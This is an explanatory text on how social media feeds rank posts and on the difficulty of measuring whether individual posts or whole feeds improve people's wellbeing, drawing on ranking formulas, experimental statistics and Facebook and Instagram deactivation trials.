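# Measuring whether online content does people good, and what platforms could optimise for instead of engagement

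## What would it mean for a post to do good, and how does a feed choose posts?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a particular person. Video sites, music services, news apps and online shops all use one. On social media the items are posts, and ranking is the automated choice and ordering of posts in each person's feed. Facebook ranks posts for more than two billion people, according to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021).

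The first such systems relied on people's opinions. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held in 2020, describes GroupLens, a system from the mid-1990s. GroupLens collected single-keystroke ratings from readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, and predicted what each reader would like from the ratings of similar readers. But getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved hard, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking headlines and buying things, and later commenting and watching. Engagement is the general name for such actions on an item, and most feeds today choose posts mainly by predicting it.

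A click is decent evidence that a post interested the reader, but much weaker evidence that it improved anything in the reader's life or anyone else's. No platform can observe such improvement directly, so a platform that aims for it needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal.

### How a feed chooses

In an invented example, a coach crashes outside a town, and a volunteer at the local hospital posts a photograph of the wreck with an appeal for blood donors. An hour later, a woman who lives nearby but doesn't follow the hospital's account opens her app. Whether she sees the appeal depends on a series of steps that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes as common to many large systems.

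In the first step, moderation, people and software remove posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, possibly billions of posts, down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this viewer at this moment. This step is fast and deliberately keeps too many posts. A ranking model then scores each candidate. Many systems add a last pass that compares the high-scoring posts with one another, so that one topic or source does not fill the feed.

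X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its feed, which makes the steps easier to see. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August 2026 version, counts a few thousand candidate posts per request. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and others are posts that a model has matched to her past behaviour (the appeal would have to get in this way). After scoring, the system keeps 50 posts and shows 35. It keeps the extra 15 because a visibility check after ranking removes some posts.

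The scoring itself has two stages. For every candidate the model makes about sixty separate predictions: how likely this viewer is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute or report it, how many seconds she will spend on it. None of these is a prediction of the post's worth. A value model, the formula that adds up weighted predictions, then turns them into one number:

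score(v, p) = w₁·P₁(v, p) + w₂·P₂(v, p) + … + wₙ·Pₙ(v, p)

P₁(v, p) is the predicted probability that viewer v takes action 1 on post p, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives that action. Unwelcome reactions get negative weights. The example below compares the blood appeal with a clip of a dog falling into a pond, using invented weights and probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Dog clip: probability | Dog clip: points | Blood appeal: probability | Blood appeal: points |
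|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.002 | −0.10 | 0.006 | −0.30 |
| Score | | | 0.48 | | 0.40 |

The clip ranks first. If the platform doubles the weight on shares to 20, the clip scores 0.78 and the appeal 0.90, so the appeal moves ahead, although neither the posts nor the woman has changed. X also adjusts scores after the sum, and one adjustment multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. If she follows the dog's owner but not the account that posted the appeal, the appeal's score falls to 0.675 and the clip ranks first again. Neither the sum nor the adjustment includes a term for whether she gives blood.

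X's real weights in August 2026 were 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for a copied link, as Hutchinson reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026). Reporting a post to moderators had a weight of −234. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given viewer will take that action, and that past likes and reports are not added up in the score, so the rumour that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, so they need a very large multiplier to affect the score at all.

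Platforms keep changing these numbers. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. The list of actions changes too. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out how long a person would pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, since people stare at trashy posts they would never share. The 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each second a person is predicted to pause.

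*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms and modifications beyond a single sum. Some have nothing to do with engagement. A platform can add a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and rates, for example, how informative or toxic a post is. It can also add the predicted answer to a survey question about the post. In principle, the sum can include anything a model can estimate for one viewer and one post, so the form of the value model does not commit a platform to engagement, but it is difficult to find an estimate of benefit worth adding.

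### Four meanings of "maximise"

Critics often say that platforms maximise engagement, and executives sometimes say they maximise something better. It is hard to assess either claim without knowing which decision the measure governs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of decision.

The highest level is the company goal: a figure that the leadership watches, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of views going to posts that break the rules. The second level is a team's goal for the next six to twelve months. The team's score is the difference between users who get its changes and a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old system. The third level is the launch decision. Before a change launches to everyone, engineers try it on some users for a week or two and look at clicks, views and quality measures. The lowest level is the ranking formula, where "maximise"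 means only that posts with a higher weighted sum of predictions go nearer the top.

The same change can look bad at one level and good at another. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group. A launch test that measured only two weeks of viewing time would probably have led YouTube to drop the change.

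For wellbeing, which is roughly how well a person's life is going, the level matters even more. Suppose a platform asks a random sample of users every month how satisfied they are with their lives. The average is easy to track as a company goal but nearly impossible to interpret, because a recession or a long winter will move it too. It becomes more useful when the platform compares users with a holdout group. Both groups live through the same winter, so with enough people and enough months, a gap between them is the effect of the team's work. The measure mostly fails at launch. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom shift wellbeing, satisfaction or polarisation by enough for a typical experiment to detect, though they can shift how many people report a specific experience such as harassment. The ranking formula can't use a monthly questionnaire directly, because it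 needs a number for each viewer and each post. Somebody would first have to build a model linking particular posts to later answers.

A wellbeing survey might be good enough to judge a platform's work over a year but useless for deciding whether to show the dog post or the blood appeal first. So the claims that wellbeing can and cannot be optimised may both be true of the same survey on the same platform.

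### Good for whom, and compared with what?

The social impact of a post is the difference it makes to the lives of its viewers and other people, and to society, compared with what the viewers would otherwise have seen. If the platform removes the appeal from a feed of 35 posts, every post below it moves up a place and the thirty-sixth post is added at the bottom. The impact of showing the appeal is the difference between the effects of the two feeds. A dog clip that makes the woman laugh has almost no impact if another dog clip would have taken its place. A dull notice from the water company has a large impact if it stops her drinking contaminated water and she would have seen no other warning.

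Engineers already reason this way about whole products. IEEE 7010, a standard on wellbeing and AI, recommends measuring users' wellbeing before and after a product change and comparing the difference with that of a control group of non-users, according to Partnership on AI. Measuring the effect of a single post this way is much harder.

The definition also includes three beneficiaries: the viewer, other people, and society. "Other people" are particular people affected by what viewers do after seeing the post, and many of them may never use the platform. Stray and colleagues give the example of recommendations that send crowds to a formerly obscure place, whose residents had no say. "Society" covers what people hold in common, such as accurate public information, trust in institutions, or how much political opponents loathe each other.

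A single post can do good in some of these ways and harm in others. Suppose the woman sees the photograph of the wreck, sleeps badly, and gives blood in the morning. She had a worse night than if she had seen the dog clip, but her blood saved a patient. If the appeal also claimed, falsely, that the hospital had sold its blood reserves abroad, the anger might well bring in more donors. But thousands of people would believe something untrue about their hospital, and a few of them may stay away when they are ill. The post would leave the patients better off, but the viewer and the town's public life worse off.

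Whether the post did good on balance depends on how much each of these effects counts, which more data will not settle. A value model that adds them up still has to set their relative weights. Stray and colleagues similarly note that a system that considers only individual wellbeing may harm society. Measurement is also a problem, because a survey of viewers would pick up the woman's bad night but miss the patient.

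### What is good for the viewer

Even leaving aside other people and society, there is no agreed account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Four accounts are useful to know.

On the hedonic account, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant feeling and little pain. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) connects this account with Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians. Researchers measure hedonic wellbeing by asking people how often and how strongly they felt happy, sad or angry over some period. Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of their life as a whole. Surveys measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". Psychologists usually group the two as "subjective wellbeing", but they can diverge. For example, the parents of a newborn may have miserable nights and still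 be satisfied with their lives.

A third account says that getting what they want is good for people, whether or not it feels pleasant. The fourth says that some things, usually knowledge, friendship and the use of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This is close to the Greek idea of flourishing, which psychologists study as eudaimonic wellbeing. Even within that tradition, researchers agree on little. A review that Docherty and Biega cite found 45 versions of eudaimonic wellbeing in the literature, with 63 different measures.

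Which posts a feed shows depends on what we mean by "doing good". On another evening, the same woman might have three posts in front of her: the dog in the pond, school reunion photographs she has been hoping to find all week, which show that her old classmates have done very well, and a close friend's description of starting chemotherapy. The details are debatable, but something like this seems plausible.

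| Account of what is good for her | Order of the three posts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | Dog, reunion, friend | The clip is funny, the reunion bittersweet, the illness frightening |
| Life satisfaction | Friend, dog, reunion | The illness makes her own troubles look small; the classmates' houses do the opposite |
| Getting what she wants | Reunion, friend, dog | She was looking for the photographs, would want to know about the illness, and never asked for a dog |
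| Goods such as knowledge and friendship | Friend, reunion, dog | The news matters to a friendship, and the reunion renews some old ties |

The third account sounds the most respectful of users, and platforms like it because behaviour seems to show what people want. But people may not endorse every want they act on. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which many people say they watch more television than they endorse in hindsight. The 2022 synthesis has a harder case. If a platform can infer that somebody has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm people with that condition, should it refuse to show the videos even when the person has plainly asked for them? The answer is probably yes on the hedonic and fourth accounts. On the third, it depends on whether the request expresses what the person really wants, which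 is the question in dispute.

Docherty and Biega object to the whole enterprise on two grounds. First, they argue that wellbeing is a contested notion that varies with time and place, so anyone who builds a measure of it into software is judging how people should live. They add that appeals to what is "natural" for human beings have been used to deny women the vote and to justify colonial rule. Second, they argue that wellbeing depends heavily on conditions outside any app, including income, housing, pollution, access to health care, and how class, race, gender and disability affect all of these. Telling users to spend their screen time better therefore puts the burden on the people least able to change their situation, while the platform keeps its profitable traffic.

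The first point is right that choosing between a mood questionnaire and a life satisfaction scale is partly a moral choice, and a platform that chooses without saying so has chosen for everyone. But this does not make all measures equally arbitrary. Governments have used wellbeing statistics for policy for years, and Partnership on AI argues that these reflect a consensus built up over decades. The OECD's Better Life Index, for instance, combines crime rates with a survey question on whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Some posts are also bad on every account in the table. For example, it is hard to see how a campaign of threats could be good for its target on any of them.

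The second ground is a weaker objection to defining social impact as a difference. If rent and illness explain most of how people's lives are going, the feed's contribution may be small and hard to detect, but it is still the part that the platform controls. Part of the objection still holds, because the same post can have opposite effects on people in different circumstances. If an advertisement for a cheap loan reaches a salaried reader and a reader three months behind on the rent, its average effect across the two doesn't describe its effect on either of them.

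### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law could affect every proxy in the chapters ahead. It is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control.

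Feeds had this problem well before anyone worked out the mathematics for ranking. The first news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, which was a reasonable guess while headlines were written for other purposes. Once clicks determined what was shown, the systems rewarded headlines that drew clicks, whatever the article was like. Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page after clicking, which is harder to inflate with a headline. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that such fixes can replace one problem with another that is harder to measure, since optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

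## Why is the effect of a single post so hard to measure?

Suppose a platform tries to measure how the blood appeal affected the woman who saw it. It recorded that she paused on the appeal for nine seconds and scrolled on. A month later it asks how satisfied she is with her life, and she answers 7 out of 10. To work out what the appeal contributed to that 7, the platform would also need to know what she would have answered after the same month if she had not seen it, which it cannot observe.

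### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the post, so researchers compare groups. For each of many viewers, software randomly picks whether to show the post or whatever ranked next. Because the choice is random, the two groups are alike on average in health, income, temperament and everything else, including things nobody has measured. The difference between their later survey answers is an estimate of the post's average effect.

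Comparing groups in an experiment measures only the average effect of a post. If the groups differ by a tenth of a point, the experiment can't show whether a particular person felt better, worse or no different. An average would often be good enough for ranking, but the average effect of one post is tiny compared with all the other reasons why one person is happier than another.

### Ten thousand other posts

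How many people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. Call the effect d and measure it in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of answers across people. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and they want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. With n people per group, random error in the difference between the two averages is about √(2/n) SD. To reach 80 per cent power, d has to be 2.8 times as large as that error: 1.96 to pass the threshold for significance, plus a margin of 0.84 so that four experiments in five pass it. Solving for n gives

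n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD therefore takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one of 0.01 SD takes about 157,000. A large platform can run both experiments, but if one person in twenty answers the survey, it would have to invite more than three million people per group for the second.

Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Suppose an improved feed raises wellbeing by the full 0.05 SD in two months, during which each user sees 10,000 posts, or about 170 a day. If every post contributes equally, each adds 0.000005 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take about 628 billion people per group, roughly 75 times the world's population. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so dividing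 the effect by 10,000 multiplies that number by a hundred million.

Surveying people before the experiment as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed. Someone who is content in March will probably be content in May, and these lasting differences between people add noise to the comparison. The usual remedy, known as CUPED, appears in *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024). Analysts subtract from each person's final answer the part that the earlier answer predicts, then compare the groups on what remains. If r is the correlation between the two answers, the number needed falls to 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d². A correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half.

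| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group | People per group with a baseline survey (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million | 8 million |
| 0.000005 | 628 billion | 320 billion |

So baseline surveys can make an experiment on a whole feed much cheaper, but they do not rescue the experiment on an average post.

The calculation makes two assumptions that are certainly not exactly true. One is that the effects of posts add up. The first diet video someone watches may do nothing while the fiftieth has a large effect, in which case a post's effect depends on the posts around it. The other is that all posts contribute equally, when more plausibly most do nothing and a few matter. If ten of the 10,000 posts produced the whole 0.05 SD, each would have an effect of 0.005 SD, and about 628,000 people per group would be enough to detect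 one of them.

The total effect can also be small because larger positive and negative effects cancel out. If 5,025 posts each raised wellbeing by 0.001 SD and 4,975 each lowered it by the same amount, the total would still be 0.05 SD, but each post's effect would be 200 times as large as if all 10,000 had contributed equally. An experiment on one of these posts would need 15.7 million people per group, which is huge but not impossible for a platform with billions of users.

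The platform would still have to know which posts to test. Suppose it runs a separate experiment on every one of the 10,000 posts, each large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that matters. It will find about eight of the ten posts that matter. At the 5 per cent significance level, it will also get about 500 false alarms from the other 9,990, so nearly all of its discoveries will be wrong. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but each experiment would then need more people to find the same eight.

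Occasionally a single item is so prominent that its effect may show up in national statistics. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title is the telephone number of a suicide helpline. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic’s hip hop song …*, used earlier trends to predict how many calls and suicides there would have been without the song. Over 34 days of intense public attention, around the song's release and two televised awards ceremonies, the helpline received 9,915 more calls than predicted, an increase of 6.9 per cent, and there were 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for suicides is wide, from 36 to 453 fewer deaths, and without a randomised comparison, something else on those days could have contributed.

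Still, the case shows that the effect of a single item can be measured when the item reaches an enormous audience at known times, its message is aimed at one specific outcome, and officials already count that outcome every day. Hardly any post meets all three conditions. A life satisfaction survey would not have picked up the effect, because preventing 245 deaths among more than 300 million people would not detectably change the national average.

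### Delay

Suppose a video persuades a teenager to take up the guitar. For the first month, the main results are sore fingers and annoyed neighbours, so a survey at that point would score the video as slightly harmful. Two years later, the teenager joins a band and makes friends through it.

Experiments have found reversals of this kind, at least for activity on the platform. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula, so they saw more clickbait and more pages full of advertisements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this group was more active than other users after one month, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but less active after two years.

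The longer researchers wait to measure an effect, the more participants close their accounts, change their habits or stop answering surveys. If the post itself makes unhappy people more likely to leave, those who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable, even though the groups were randomly assigned. Researchers can try to predict the later effect from early measures, but this requires further assumptions about how the two are related.

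### One post, different viewers

An accurate average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a run of diet videos raises wellbeing by 0.01 SD for 98 per cent of viewers, who pick up a few recipes, and lowers it by 0.49 SD for the 2 per cent who have an eating disorder. The average effect is 0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.49 = 0, so a study that measured only the average across all viewers wouldn't reveal the harm, however large its sample. An experiment limited to viewers with eating disorders would need only about 65 people per group to detect it.

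In practice, it is hard to work out who those viewers are. Platforms do not usually hold medical records, and many people would object if they did. Behaviour offers some clues. For example, Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document from Meta, Instagram's owner, on teenagers who said that the app regularly made them feel bad about their bodies. According to 段, writing for the Taiwanese news site cnyes, Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5 per cent of posts were "eating disorder adjacent", meaning that they prominently displayed body parts, contained explicit judgements about body types or featured disordered eating. For the others, the share was 3.3 per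 cent.

This means that people who differ in how a post affects them may also differ in how often they see posts like it, so an average over all users understates vulnerable users' exposure. The finding does not show that the posts caused the bad feelings. Meta's researchers acknowledged this and added that some of the teenagers may have sought out such material.

An eating disorder diagnosis may also be a poor guide to which users a post will upset. Képernyőidő's *Mérgező motiváció* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a study at Osnabrück University in which 131 women looked at the same 30 Instagram posts of slim, athletic women. The best predictor of feeling worse about their bodies afterwards was a habit of comparing themselves with people they thought more attractive. The severity of eating disorder symptoms did not predict it on its own. A platform that protected only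 users with a likely diagnosis would therefore miss many of the people the pictures upset. The study measured feelings immediately after viewing, so it doesn't show which group suffers lasting harm.

Platforms disagree about how often such differences matter. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several platforms reported large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others had found them rare. Platforms can act without diagnosing anybody by looking at exposure. YouTube researchers have described a change meant to reduce the amount of "unhealthy" content watched by the most exposed 5 per cent of users, rather than by the average user.

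### People who never saw the post

To count benefits to people like the patient who receives the woman's blood, researchers have to measure outcomes across a whole area, regardless of who saw the post.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, ran Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen zip codes in 13 American states. The advertisements were 20-second videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. The campaign targeted three quarters of the zip codes in half of the counties and one quarter in the other half. It reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas, and a typical user received two to four videos.

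During the three days before each holiday, the distance people travelled fell by about one percentage point more in the heavily targeted counties than in the lightly targeted ones. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change. In the two weeks beginning five days after the holiday, the targeted zip codes had 3.5 per cent fewer recorded infections than the others (95 per cent interval, 0.7 to 6.2 per cent). Those counts include everyone in the zip code, even people without a Facebook account. A survey of viewers would have found some cancelled trips and perhaps some disappointment about missing the family dinner, but it would have missed the benefit to other people, which may have been most of the total.

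This campaign used several videos rather than one post, and measuring its effect required thousands of zip codes and an outcome that health departments were already counting. If a post prompts someone to call a lonely uncle, no department records whether his week improves.

### When a test on some users misses what happens to everyone

Randomised experiments normally assume that what one person sees has no effect on anyone else in the experiment. Social media makes violations of this assumption, called interference, hard to avoid. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of users in the control group who see posts that their friends in the treatment group liked. The control group has then received a little of the treatment, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

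Interference can also occur between strangers, because a platform typically trains its ranking model on everyone's behaviour together. If the test group is shown newer posts, it clicks on newer posts, and a model trained on those clicks may recommend newer posts to the control group as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on video recommendations and treats its estimates as lower bounds for this reason, even though only 10 per cent of users were in the treatment group.

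Small experiments also miss how creators would respond to a change in ranking. Suppose a platform tests a ranking that favours patient explanations over boasting on 1 per cent of users. Those users see more of the explanations that already exist, but creators have little reason to write more of them, since 99 per cent of the audience still has the old ranking. After a full launch, creators, including users' friends, would notice what now gets attention and change what they post.

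Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give this gap a formal definition. Let π₀ be the old ranking, π₁ the new one and Y the outcome. The platform wants to know the effect of switching everyone:

τ* = E[Y(π₁) | everyone on π₁] − E[Y(π₀) | everyone on π₀]

An experiment that gives the new ranking to a share ρ of users measures something else, because both groups live in the same mixed environment:

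τ(ρ) = E[Y(π₁) | share ρ on π₁] − E[Y(π₀) | share ρ on π₁]

The bias is τ(ρ) − τ*. When ρ is small, the mixed environment is almost the old one, so the old ranking is tested under nearly normal conditions, while the new ranking is tested without the audience, creators and training data it would eventually have. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, expect the bias usually to favour the old system. In one of their two cases, tests of a new thumbnail format showed no clear effect, but analyses after launch consistently showed an improvement. They suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, but they did not test that explanation separately, and they publish no effect sizes.

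The same bias could hide harm. A change that rewards outrage might look harmless in a small test, when few people have any reason to write outraged posts, but do damage a year after launch.

Some outcomes describe groups rather than individuals. One is segregation, the extent to which the audiences of different politicians and newspapers do not overlap. An experiment that asks individuals about their attitudes isn't designed to measure this. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian political and news accounts on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and simulated a switch to a chronological feed. Segregation fell in every simulation when all users switched, and in 86 per cent of simulations when a random tenth of users did. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including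 that users never retweet a source they did not retweet the month before.

Researchers can reduce interference between friends by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to one ranking, as Breza and colleagues did with zip codes. But this makes the sample-size problem worse, because people in the same town tend to give slightly similar answers, so each extra respondent there adds less information. If c is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same town, and m is the number of respondents per town, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)c times as many people. With 1,000 respondents per town and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about 11, so detecting an effect of 0.01 SD takes 1.7 million people per group instead of 157,000.

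Zheng and Zhao also suggest training a separate model on each group's data, though they say this can be prohibitively expensive. Alternatively, they suggest raising the treated share to half and checking whether the estimated effect grows. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) see a general trade-off. Experiments on live platforms are realistic but don't isolate users from one another well, while surveys, mock feeds and simulations do so by removing much of what makes a platform social.

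### Using the records that already exist

If experiments on single posts aren't feasible, researchers might look at existing records instead. Platforms have logged billions of views, and users leave behind a lot of writing from which researchers can try to infer their mood.

The people who see a post differ from those who don't even before it appears, because users choose whom to follow and the feed selects posts partly based on their past behaviour. Someone who has just lost a job may read more about redundancies and also feel worse, even if the reading is not the cause. The job loss is a confounder, a factor that affects both what people see and how they are doing.

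More data reduces random error but not confounding. To identify an effect of 0.000005 SD from records, an analyst would have to remove every other difference between viewers and non-viewers to within a few millionths of a standard deviation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem in estimating which ranking weights keep users coming back, where records give more precise answers than experiments but with a bias that is hard to remove credibly.

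Records look more promising for large doses, such as months of using a particular feed. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026) is a study of this kind on Bluesky, a Twitter-like platform where users can choose between feeds. One of these, News, collects headlines from verified news organisations. The full dataset covers 2.37 million users, with about 26 million posts and 45 million comments.

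Pal and colleagues counted users as exposed from the first day they bookmarked the News feed or interacted with a post on it. The comparison users had other feeds but never engaged with News, so the researchers assigned them artificial start dates with the same distribution over time as the exposed users' dates. For every user, they collected 520 measures from at least 30 days before the start date, including how often the person posted, which phrases they used and how depressed, anxious or lonely their writing seemed. A classifier used these measures to estimate each user's propensity score, the probability that someone with that history would engage with News. The researchers sorted users into ten bands by score, dropped three that had too few people, and compared exposed and unexposed users within each remaining band. That left groups of 81,345 and 83,711 (the abstract and the methods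 section disagree about which is which). After matching, only 4 of the 520 measures still differed between the groups by more than 0.15 SD.

| Measure after exposure | Exposed users relative to comparison users | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Depression in writing | 51% higher | 0.86 |
| Anxiety in writing | 36% higher | 0.47 |
| Stress in writing | 28% higher | 0.46 |
| Suicidal thoughts in writing | 16% higher | 0.22 |
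| Loneliness in writing | 41% lower | −0.70 |
| Comments per day | 2.04 against 0.28 | 0.17 |

Pal and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which news strains people emotionally but connects them with others. That is plausible, but the effect sizes are harder to believe. Even large ranking changes seldom reach 0.05 SD, and a difference of 0.86 SD is about seventeen times that. The outcomes are not the same, though, because the ranking experiments relied on surveys.

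Confounding could account for some of it. Matching balances only what the 520 measures capture, and they describe the past. If a user's brother is sent to a war on Tuesday and the user opens the News feed on Wednesday, the preceding month's posts won't show why. The start dates may also explain some of the sevenfold difference in commenting, because an exposed user's period begins on a day when that person was active on Bluesky, whereas a comparison user's artificial date can fall in a quiet spell.

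The study's method of inferring wellbeing is at least as serious a problem. The classifiers learned to recognise depression, anxiety and loneliness from the words and short phrases in Reddit forums devoted to them. Somebody who comments on a famine will write about death and despair whether or not they are depressed. Exposed users also wrote "they" and similar pronouns 91 per cent more often than comparison users, and "I" and "me" 6 per cent less often. Pal and colleagues take this shift as a sign of less self-absorption, but it is also how people write about the news. It would probably lower a loneliness score based on people describing their own isolation. A change of subject could therefore produce both the bad result and the good one even if people felt no different.

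Their finding about bookmarks has similar weaknesses. Each additional bookmarked feed was associated with about fifteen times as large an increase in depression in users' writing as each additional comment. They interpret this as a sign that passive reading is worse than taking part. But one bookmark can bring in months of headlines, so it is hardly comparable to one comment. Bookmarking was also associated with less anger and less suicidal language.

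The study also leaves out people who wrote nothing after their start date. It would miss someone who left Bluesky because the news upset them, as well as someone who read the news every morning without writing anything and felt better informed. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not establish causality and that their measures are not clinical, and they recommend adding validated mental health surveys. Surveying the same users would help to separate changes in their mood from changes in what they write about, but the confounding would remain because people would still have chosen whether to open the News feed.

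## What have experiments on whole feeds found about people's lives?

Researchers can change everything in a person's feed for several weeks and then ask how that person is doing, even though no platform can test most posts one at a time. The crudest version of this experiment removes the feed entirely.

### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that paid Americans to give up Facebook for the four weeks ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,743 users with an advertisement for a study of "internet browsing" that didn't mention deactivation. Each person named the smallest payment they would accept for deactivating their account, and about 61 per cent named less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of these people to receive $102 for leaving, and the rest kept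 using Facebook as usual.

Those who left scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of wellbeing. They were happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less depressed and anxious. The rise in the index was 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

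They also spent 15 per cent less time on news, and their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD, partly because people's views on policy moved closer together. So a month without Facebook seems to have been good for the people who left. The effect on society is harder to judge, because they became less divided but also less informed.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run in partnership with researchers at Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Its main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone had agreed to leave for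 a while, so both groups knew the study was about leaving. This makes it less likely that one group gave more positive answers just to please the researchers.

At the end, participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is statistically significant. The Instagram result is significant on its own (p = 0.016), but after correction for the 61 outcomes in the wider study it misses the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

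Both effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and the three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". A meta-analysis of 419 trials found that the average psychological intervention improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD, about five times as much as leaving Facebook did.

The effects may be larger than average in some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, and the estimates for men and older women were less than half that. People aged 35 and over gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the Instagram groups differ is borderline (p = 0.062).

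About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 minutes a day less and spent all of that time in other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total phone time fell by only 9 minutes. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and provides almost no evidence about the effects of spending less time on a phone. This is the right comparison for social impact as defined earlier, but an effect of 0.041 SD is compatible with all of these apps being bad for people, or all of them being good.

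The estimates have tended to shrink as trials have grown. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average effect, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, comes from a trial with only 140 people. When the researchers applied common non-experimental methods to their own participants, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is another reason to distrust estimates based on records of who chose to see what.

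Even the large trial has an unusual sample. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1 per cent of them took part. The sample leaves out people who would not leave Facebook for $25 a week, and they may be the people who get the most out of it or find it hardest to stop.

### Wanting an app and wishing it away

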